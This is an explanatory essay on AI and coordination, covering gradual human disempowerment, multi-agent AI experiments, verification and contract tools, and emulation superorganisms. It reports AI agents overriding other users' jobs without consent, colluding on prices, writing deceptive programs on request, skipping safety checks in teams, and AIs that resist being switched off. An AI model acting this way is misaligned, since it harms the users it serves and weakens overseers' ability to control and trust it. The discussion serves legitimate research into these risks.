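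States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They need little tax from their citizens, and many of them give citizens little say. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a windfall that makes taxpayers less important. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and AI might change that too.

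### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Duvenaud is one of the authors of the best-known attempt to combine these pressures into a single argument. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system setting out to take it. The argument has six steps:

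1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them in line partly by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, which stops them from straying too far from what people will put up with.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, the need disappears. Deliberate control weakens too, since people without wages have less to spend.
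4. Where a system already rewards harmful conduct, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for rules that make it richer, and media written by AI can make handing over more decisions seem normal.
6. Eventually people cannot command enough resources to influence events, and perhaps not enough to survive.

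Much AI safety research tries to make each system aligned, meaning that it does what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough. A company's perfectly obedient AI system will serve the company's interests, and competition may push those interests away from what any of its customers, workers or even directors would choose.

### Would anyone stay in charge?

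*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. Wages would disappear, but the machines' income would go to their owners, and AI advisers could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Human owners would also remain the richest customers for culture. The leading states and AI companies are run by a few dozen people, who are few enough to strike a deal and who, with aligned AI, would have truthful advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control. The essay therefore predicts extreme concentration of power among humans. It suggests, as a rough guess, that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

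Defenders of the argument answer that property rights protect people only as far as the state enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can't if she loses her shares, so a population without wages depends much more on the state's goodwill. They also doubt that people who hold power formally will keep it in practice. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has no say in how the government spends it. But the example also counts against the argument, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Their opponents beheaded one and drove out another.

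Much of the dispute is about whether a group that keeps humans in charge must fall behind a group that doesn't. Defenders think it must, because every human check takes time. Critics reply that an aligned AI could compete just as ruthlessly for its owners and let them decide later what to do with what it gains. The critics are right if owners can trust their AI without checking it. But if trust still requires slow checks, a group that skips them gains an advantage, and the owners are in the same position as the two banks.

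Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead criticises such scenarios for leaving out conflict. They describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts this, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Such reactions make a smooth slide into powerlessness less plausible, though an upheaval could also end badly.

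*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that most of the work on this problem can wait, because a slow change gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. But people would be losing their means of responding in the meantime. A general strike, for example, would stop being a threat once the economy no longer ran on human labour. This holds even if the critics are right about the few who own the machines, because most people would still have lost their leverage.

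### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

These arguments concern whole societies. Researchers can test something narrower, which is how groups of AI agents behave. Hammond and colleagues sort the possible failures by what the agents want:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents with the same goal fail to reach it.
- **Conflict** occurs when agents with partly different goals end up with a result that some could have improved on without hurting the others. It includes wars and overfishing.
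- **Collusion** occurs when agents cooperate although the rest of us want them to compete.

To show how AI agents can fail to coordinate, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. Either convention works if everyone follows it. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

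Their main example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 set of simulations in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

The evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised profit margins by 9% where a station had competitors, and by 28% in markets with exactly two stations. The condition for cooperation derived earlier helps explain how this can happen without a secret agreement. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rival notices, and an algorithm can detect and match the cut almost at once. The fast detection that helps states keep a treaty also helps sellers keep prices high. Sellers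 would not need advanced AI for this, because the petrol algorithms were much simpler than today's agents.

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to fade as AI gets better at communicating, but thought conflict and collusion might get worse. The results of experiments from 2026 are more mixed.

### A team in which nobody checks the whole

A person who does a job alone is clearly responsible for the result. But when eight people split the work, the result can be harmful even if each part is sound, and each person may think that preventing the harm was someone else's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether it occurs among AI agents with a common goal.

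In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average spending to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test records, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else were discharged. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

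A single agent wrote the whole program in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. They also set a second task, which was to build a news recommender that had to weigh page views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' average safety scores were than a single agent's.

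| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (most capable) | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |

The experiment measures how far a team of agents departs from the choice that the same model makes alone. A program that treats fewer patients isn't simply worse, since it also costs less. Greater capability did not reliably close the gap between the team's choice and the single model's. The results also mean that a developer who tests one agent alone can't tell how a team of the same agents will behave.

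The researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts to find out why. It found that teams on the sepsis task were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to attempt a repair when they discovered this. Across the models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and repair, the difference was only about 4 points. This is a correlation, but it fits diffusion of responsibility well. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, so something else probably contributed there too.

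Several sensible remedies failed. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one coder became responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's files. This brought teams back into the range of a single agent on the sepsis task, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the news task.

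A named lead would work better than urging agents in general to take responsibility for the whole program, because the whole program is the lead's assigned task. An agent that stays within a narrower task is usually doing what its developer wants, since agents that took initiative wherever they liked would be dangerous in other ways. Where agents have different owners, liability rules might have to assign that wider responsibility instead.

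### One agent each, or one for everyone

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents all worked for the same employer, whereas Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user and had them all draw on one resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that received every user's requests. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. The table gives the results for Opus 5 when team members could message one another.

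| Shared resource | Team | Coordinator | Best remedy | Team with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% | A lead with instructions to rank jobs by value | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Queue for testing and merging code (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% | A known order of priority, with the last job dropped | 97% |
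| Full clinic calendar (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 70.5% | 84.3% | Three written instructions | 95.3% |
| Group meal or trip (one user's special request honoured) | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the team's rate | No checkout until the agent has read its messages, plus notes on items and acknowledgements from their owners | 79% of failed runs succeeded when repeated, against 46% without the remedy |

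The computing budget comes closest to a commons. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, but the budget was 100 million. The most important jobs had to be given priority, but usually nobody decided which those were. Larger teams were also more passive. In groups of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something, compared with only 10% in groups of sixteen.

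GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can therefore look better coordinated because some members override others, and a regulator who measured only total output would miss that.

At the clinic, fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, even when they had all the facts. The written instructions told them not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The final comparison with the coordinator makes the team look better than it should, because the coordinator's score comes from runs without these instructions. Opus 5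 teams that could only read shared notes and the calendar succeeded 81% of the time, compared with about 70% for teams that could also send messages.

Group orders failed largely because agents checked out too early. In 94–99% of team runs that reached checkout, someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had read it in only 47–67%. Putting a single lead in charge of checkout made almost no difference. When the researchers repeated Opus 5's failed runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

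Groups of AI agents sometimes do badly because their members reason too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that all saw the same record and had to choose where to send their requests. A group could complete at most eight jobs. In some groups the agents got no number, in some they all got the same number, and in some each got a different one. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 6 with no number and 5.1 with the same number. Gemini's results were similar, while Haiku's agents all made the same choice whatever they saw. Overall, the popular option drew almost the same share of requests whether the numbers were the same or different, so different numbers helped by getting each group to split up in the right proportions. Drawing lots does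 much the same for the fishers at Alanya, who would otherwise all head for the best site.

GovSim's agents ruined their resources by taking too much. The newer models more often left resources idle, started too late or failed to finish. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but agents can clearly mismanage a commons in ways other than overuse.

### From simulated teams to states and economies

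By the definition used here, most of these failures were manageable. A few sentences of instruction fixed the merge queue and the clinic, and a lead with a written standard fixed the sepsis program. But the researchers had advantages that governments lack: they could see every message, repeat a failed run as often as they liked, and impose a new rule on every agent at once. Rival companies or states would first have to agree on who should lead, and each would worry about how the lead might later use its authority. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a lead may not be available where groups of agents form on their own, and cite a real case from 2026 in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki.

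The coordinator's success is also weak evidence for central control, because it had everyone's request and no interests of its own. A coordinator for a whole economy would come close to Bostrom's singleton, and people would have good reason to ask whose interests it served.

The experiments may make agents look worse than they would be in practice, because the agents had little chance to build reputations or punish one another over years, which is how many human groups learn to cooperate. But the tests were also easy in some ways, since no agent could gain a permanent lead by cheating and most scenarios had a compromise that would have served the group well.

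None of the experiments tested what happens when institutions stop needing people. A simulated clinic can show whether agents book patients in time, but not how a government would treat citizens whose labour it no longer needed. The evidence that it might treat them badly still comes from history and argument, although such treatment would be much harder to reverse than a bad booking rule.

The remedies did not transfer well between settings either. Appointing a lead rescued small groups that shared a computing budget, but it did almost nothing for group orders, where the agents needed to read their messages before paying. Someone writing rules for group orders in advance, based on what worked for the computing budget, would probably have appointed a lead and done nothing to make the agents read their messages first.

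## Could the same technology make coordination easier?

The remedies that worked in those experiments suggest that AI agents could become good at coordinating. AI agents might also help people and governments make agreements they cannot reach today. Some deals fail because negotiating costs too much, or because the parties hide what they know, cannot check on each other, or cannot commit to keeping their word.

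### Cheaper negotiation

A company that trains AI models might pay five dollars to use a photographer's archive, but finding the photographer and agreeing on terms would cost more than that. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents would make such deals. The photographer's agent keeps the pictures private, buyers' agents find that agent through shared protocols, and the agents settle on a price within limits set by their owners. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people with clear property rights would bargain their way to efficient outcomes if bargaining were cheap enough, and AI agents could bring some markets close to that. The paper also predicts new "agentic market failures".

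Forethought would like AI delegates to handle harder negotiations too. A delegate would interview the person it represents, bargain for them, and return with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more. A neutral AI mediator could hear each side's private information and search for deals that suit everyone. But the parties will sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral mediator, and nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need. Forethought suggests starting with disputes such as what temperature to keep an office.

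Cheaper negotiation doesn't help if everyone would gain by breaking the deal. Suppose each of ten firms can save $30 million a year by replacing its workers with AI. Each firm's laid-off workers then spend less, which costs the ten firms $50 million in sales, or $5 million each. A firm that automates gains $25 million whatever the others do, so they all automate, and each saves $30 million but loses $50 million in sales. Even if negotiating an agreement not to automate cost nothing, each firm would still gain by breaking it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses a problem of this kind and concludes that free negotiation would not solve it.

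### Showing only what a deal needs

Private information is one of Fearon's obstacles to agreement, and parties often have good reason to keep it private. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might like to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, but the evidence might help an enemy destroy them. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof can establish facts about a set of data, but somebody would still have to confirm that the data describe the real forces.

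Inventors have a similar problem, because a human buyer who has seen an invention can't promise to forget it if the sale falls through. John Harrison, an English clockmaker, found a way to determine longitude at sea, then spent decades trying to collect his reward from officials who had already seen his clock. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that protects the programs and data inside from outsiders. The seller's agent reveals the invention there, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the session, including everything the buyer's agent learned.

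The hardware can protect only secrets up to a certain value. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief needs k of them to collude. If p is the chance of catching each provider and C is the penalty each one pays, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With a 50% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, a single provider can protect a secret worth $10 million, while three can protect one worth $210 million, which would cover many inventions. A secret that could decide a war may be worth far more, and a government that stole it might not pay any penalty. The calculation also assumes that the system works as designed. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on the security of the hardware and the program running on it.

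Being able to prove the truth can even make a party worse off. Suppose a country is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who cannot tell which makes a minor attack, which costs the country 1. An attacker who knows the country is strong does not attack, and one who knows it is weak makes a major attack, which costs it 4. If a trusted AI can verify strength, a strong country will always ask it to, so the attacker will infer that a silent country is weak. The country's average loss then rises from 1 to 2. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses a game like this one. The country would do better if it could commit to silence before learning whether it was strong, but once it knows it is strong, it will want to prove it.

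### Monitoring and binding promises

For monitoring, Forethought proposes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. They agree on the questions, and one of them opens its records. The auditor reports its answers to both, along with its confidence that it saw everything, and then deletes the records. This would shorten the time before cheating is discovered (D in the earlier model) without exposing unrelated secrets. Forethought considers the auditor one of the harder tools to build because it has to be extremely reliable, and suggests trying it first on financial audits and supply chains.

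Rivals would also have to trust the auditor's software. Assadi describes a 2015 contest that asked programmers to write warhead-inspection software that gave false results but looked sound to expert readers. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A state using it could have taken credit for dismantling weapons that it still had. AI might be better than people both at finding such tricks and at writing them.

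Monitoring reveals a broken promise but carries no penalty. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit money in advance and lose it if they cheat. Deposits work only if they are larger than the gain from cheating, and no country could deposit enough to outweigh permanent military superiority. A more speculative idea is the "treaty bot", a robot that rivals build together to enforce their agreement.

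There is some experimental evidence that automatic enforcement helps at smaller stakes. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI agents crossed a board of red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each agent had chips of only one colour, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but on average they broke 32% of these promises. When the researchers let the agents negotiate contracts that the game enforced automatically, joint scores rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

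The weaker agent got most of the benefit. On boards where only one agent needed help, that agent's score rose by 68%, while the stronger agent's hardly changed. Stronger parties therefore have little reason to agree to a rule that protects weaker ones, even if such a rule may be welcome.

The form of the contract mattered too. Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in ordinary language, with another AI model deciding what each one covered. On boards where both agents needed help, both finished in only 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with contracts in code. The ordinary-language contracts usually covered too few squares, and agents that had one were more likely to treat it as sufficient and refuse further trades.

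### Two programs that can read each other

In Wyse and colleagues' experiment, the game enforced the contracts. If AI agents can inspect each other's software, they may be able to make credible promises without any enforcer.

In the earlier arms example, each state got 3 if both kept their promise, 1 if both cheated and 5 if it alone cheated. Suppose now that they meet only once, so neither can threaten to end cooperation later. Each state hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other before acting. Both states choose this program:

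*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the promise. Otherwise, cheat.*

Each program detects that the other is identical and keeps the promise, so both states get 3. If one state switches to any other program, the other state's program cheats, and the state that switched gets at most 1. Neither state can gain by changing only its own program. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work published in 1984.

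The method is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to stop the two from cooperating, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a less fragile program, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds a proof within a set length and cheats otherwise. It never cooperates with a program that cheats it, because no valid proof can show that such a program will cooperate.

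Two of these programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so the theorem applies and the proof exists. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

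Readable programs would also help with the most dangerous case in the earlier model, in which a few years of hidden work make the cheater too strong to punish. The other side would see the plan before the work began. But this works only if each side can read the whole program, the program controls what its owner does, and the owner can't replace it later. For example, a state could publish a program with no plan to cheat and still build the weapon in a factory that the program has no information about.

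Readability doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium. In the paper's experiments with programs that had only partial information about each other, more information made more cooperation possible.

Assadi doubts that future AI systems will be so easy to read. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may be almost as hard for one another to understand as human brains are for us. AI models can already read ordinary code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave them 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. That is too low for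 a state whose survival depends on the answer, and these programs were not written to fool the model. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told agents to use deception, some wrote programs designed to mislead their readers.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member would accept deletion to further the group's aims. His government run by copies of one loyal mind is an example. He argued that superorganisms would outcompete emulations that cared about their own survival.

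A superorganism could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also try different training methods on millions of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to survive would resist both practices. Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind countries that allowed them.

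Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might see it as routine deletion and replace its lost members using hardware built from captured resources.

But the same loyalty could help enforce a treaty. Suppose two rival states are each run by copies of a different mind. They could form inspection teams with members from both, housed inside a program whose code is public. All the members would see the same evidence, and any of them could raise the alarm, but only in public messages too short to carry hidden information. Afterwards the team would return to an earlier saved version and forget any military secrets it had seen. Each state could then let inspectors in without giving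 the other a list of targets. Shulman thought such arrangements could grow until they joined many superorganisms into a singleton, which might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Teams often share values, but nations rarely do, and species don't. Parts of a large system have to adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. Finding and correcting every change could take more effort than it was worth. Even parts that agree about aims may fail to coordinate.

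Hanson also expected uniform copies to learn less. If one copy becomes an expert in tax law and another in surgery, there may be no way to merge them into a mind that is good at both. Replacing both with fresh copies of a single mind would lose what they had learned. Choosing minds for extreme loyalty might also have drawbacks, such as less mental agility.

Finally, Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits with less effort. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft by unrelated copies, and applying the same rights among copies of one mind would take little extra effort. He expected copies trained for the same work to coordinate somewhat better than people do, but saw no reason for this to extend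 to a whole civilisation.

The sepsis experiment gives Hanson some support, because teams of copies of one model, all sharing a goal, were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program.

Hanson's reply is more convincing about firms than about governments. A guard or treaty inspector must be loyal and competent, but need not be the best in a competitive market. Contracts also need someone to enforce them, and sovereign states have no higher authority to do so. Even if superorganisms never dominate the economy, they might still make treaties easier to enforce and dictators harder to remove.

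### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi asks more generally what could keep competition from deciding the future, and defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a precedent. Early farmers were worse fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nearly everyone eventually became a farmer, although nobody had decided that the world should farm.

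Assadi argues that any of these conditions could, in principle, prevent a repetition:

- **World government.** It could ban a practice that gives competitors an advantage but leaves everyone worse off. It might come about by agreement or by conquest. Britain's share of world output grew from about 1% to about 15% with the industrial revolution, and a similar acceleration in a country that already had 15% might leave it with nearly everything.
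- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent states could restrain themselves together, as they did when they limited CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** A group that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors. People on the Andaman Islands could go on hunting and gathering partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If competition is certain to prevail when none of these holds, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all of them fail. Assadi gives a formula but no numbers. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a world government, a 40% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 30% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that none holds is

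0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252, or about 25%.

This is a lower bound, because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. It also leaves out the possibility that people die out or lose control to AI first. If better technology raised the chance of strong coordination from 40% to 60%, the result would fall to about 17%. If all the conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 78% to bring the result down to 1%. The inputs are invented, but the arithmetic supports Assadi's point that only someone very confident about at least one of the conditions can dismiss the danger.

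A world government formed by conquest counts as a success in this calculation because someone would be choosing the future, even though most people might have preferred the competition.

### Who would benefit?

Cooperation benefits the people who take part, but it sometimes harms everyone else. In a Cournot game, a standard model of a market, firms choose how much to produce, and they earn more if they all produce less, which raises the price. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that AI agents tended to cooperate in this game when they had several rounds to do so. In a real market, this cooperation would mean higher prices for customers.

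A plot to seize power is also a coordination problem. Each conspirator has to worry that another will inform on them or back out, which protects the rest of us. Confidential auditors and self-enforcing contracts could reassure conspirators as well as honest traders. Forethought lists both coups and collusion between AI companies among the possible harms of its proposals.

Ordinary citizens could use the same tools to resist, for example by pledging to strike only if a million others do too. But the more computing power these tools need, the more they will favour the rich. Forethought also expects businesses to adopt them sooner than diplomats will, so price-fixing could get easier before arms control does.

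Forethought still wants to develop such tools, because it expects someone to build them anyway and thinks people may need them to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. It prefers versions that help large groups protect themselves, such as software that checks an institution's rules for loopholes and potential abuses. Widespread access would let people close the loopholes, but a few people with exclusive access could exploit them.

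The outsiders could also be humanity as a whole. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems to companies that want to work together. Companies can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of that but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than it suits companies, because AI systems could create a new AI to serve their combined goals.

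Hanson had hoped that AI systems would protect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs that can merge don't need those laws, so people living off their investments would lose that protection. Merging could also put safer systems at a disadvantage, because an AI that lets people switch it off cannot easily merge with one that doesn't.

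Copies of one AI could have a similar effect without any merger. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that copies loyal to one person could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. This is close to Shulman's superorganism, except that the copies would serve an owner.

Critics of the merging argument reply that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. Today's AI systems can't merge, and future ones will probably get better at cooperating gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could pull back before the harm became extreme. On this view, when people hand over control, AI systems will be only modestly better than humans at coordinating. They will also differ in power and in what they want, and such parties usually do better with law and trade than with war.

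This is a good reason not to plan only for a sudden merger of all AI systems. It is less reassuring about whether people could pull back, because stopping AI systems from becoming better than people at coordinating is itself a coordination problem.

The table marks a problem as easier or harder based on whether the technology would help prevent the harm. The people using the technology do not always want to prevent that harm.

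| Problem | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing millions of small creative works | Easier | AI delegates could make deals that are now too small to negotiate. |
| Selling an invention without having it stolen | Easier, up to a limit | A sealed system can delete what the buyer's agent saw, but a valuable enough secret is worth breaking in for. |
| Keeping an arms agreement | Unclear | Inspectors could learn less and check more, but fast growth would leave them less time to catch cheating. |
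| Protecting human property among AI systems | Unclear | AI systems may need the same laws as people, or may coordinate without them. |
| Stopping firms from replacing workers faster than is good for the firms together | Harder | AI makes replacement cheaper, and each firm gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. |
| Preventing a small group from seizing power | Harder | Conspirators could check on one another and would need fewer people to obey them. |

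## Why might institutions have to exist before the problem appears?

There are five arguments that waiting until a problem becomes clear would be too late, even if AI has by then made it easier to negotiate and to catch cheats. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some problems cannot be left to later AI. The five arguments have different premises, so it is possible to accept some and reject the rest.

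### Later parties may not want the remedy

Suppose that 1% of the minds in a digital economy rent all their abilities from specialists, never rest, and double in number every month. The other 99% keep their hobbies and double every two months. Each mind has one vote, and the hobbyists want to tax the workaholics so that their own way of life survives. At first they could easily pass the tax. After about 13 months the two groups are the same size, and from then on the hobbyists no longer have the votes to pass it.

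The example assumes that some kinds of mind spread faster than others, that copies inherit the difference, and that larger groups have more power. If all three assumptions hold, the people who want a remedy are strongest at the beginning.

Bostrom argued from similar premises that people should take control of selection. He worried about the two scenarios described earlier, in which competition eliminates either consciousness or everything enjoyable. People could try to stop the more competitive kinds of mind from arising. Checking that each copy matches the original before running it would prevent random mutations. But minds also change by learning, upgrading themselves and combining modules, and only a society that banned experiments could prevent that. Besides, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, so the competitive kind would exist from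 the start.

Bostrom therefore preferred to change what competition rewards. A ban on outsourcing mental work would often block the most efficient way to get things done. A tax on outsourcing, combined with a subsidy for minds that stay whole and conscious, would let it continue where it is most useful. If a mind that outsources earns $12,000 a year and one that doesn't earns $10,000, a $1,000 tax on the first and a $1,000 subsidy for the second would leave both with $11,000.

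People who value art and friendship could instead pay for them out of their own income, without any government policy. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough:

- **Theft.** More productive minds might seize other people's property or lobby for laws that favour themselves. They would also probably be first to claim resources in space that nobody owns yet.
- **Drift.** Some minds will lose their taste for leisure, or have copies that do. Unless as many change in the other direction, the group shrinks.
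- **Free riding.** A million people may all want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

If only one country adopted the tax, it would fall behind, just as it would if it alone limited copying. If its economy doubled every five weeks while that of an initially equal rival doubled every four, it would have about a sixth of the rival's output after a year. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep up such a policy, because it has no competitors. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of those with worthwhile lives might end up on the winning side of a war, with guaranteed protection. But the winning alliance would itself be a singleton, and Bostrom thinks people could reach the same result without the war.

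The model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) suggests that the same monitoring could succeed if it started early and fail if it started late. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A considerate variant leaves humans 10% of its resources, and a selfish one leaves them nothing. Suppose monitors take half of a selfish variant's resources when they catch it. They then have to catch at least 20% of selfish variants to stop the selfish kind from spreading. If the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch a smaller share as the selfish kind spreads. Suppose they catch 40% when nearly everyone is considerate, but only 20% once half the population is selfish. The selfish kind then dies out if it starts below half the population and takes over if it starts above half.

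The best objection to this remedy is the risk of a bad singleton, which Bostrom also acknowledged. When one state is badly run today, others overtake it, its people emigrate, and they can see better systems in neighbouring states. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks. A singleton might reduce this danger by preserving different societies within itself, but only if it was good to begin with. Creating one now would mean accepting a large and certain concentration of power to prevent an uncertain harm. This objection is much weaker against smaller measures, such as independent monitors.

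### Fair rules are easier to accept before anyone knows who will win

According to *Magna Carta Club*, the economist James Buchanan usually used drivers as his example of how real uncertainty can bring people close to unanimous agreement. Drivers can agree on who should pay for accidents because none of them knows whether they will one day be the victim or the culprit, but a driver who has just hit someone would bargain differently.

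Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the idea to the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI, and the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose each also cares about the order of magnitude of what it has, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to share equally would give each 5,000.

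As one side pulls ahead, it demands more. With a probability p of winning, its gamble is worth 10,000^p units, which gives these results:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Most the other side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | about 6,300 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 900 |

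Both countries would accept an even split until one of them had about a 92% chance of winning. A deal is still possible after that, but its terms get worse for the weaker side as that side's chances fall. Once the leader is certain to win, it has nothing to gain from a deal.

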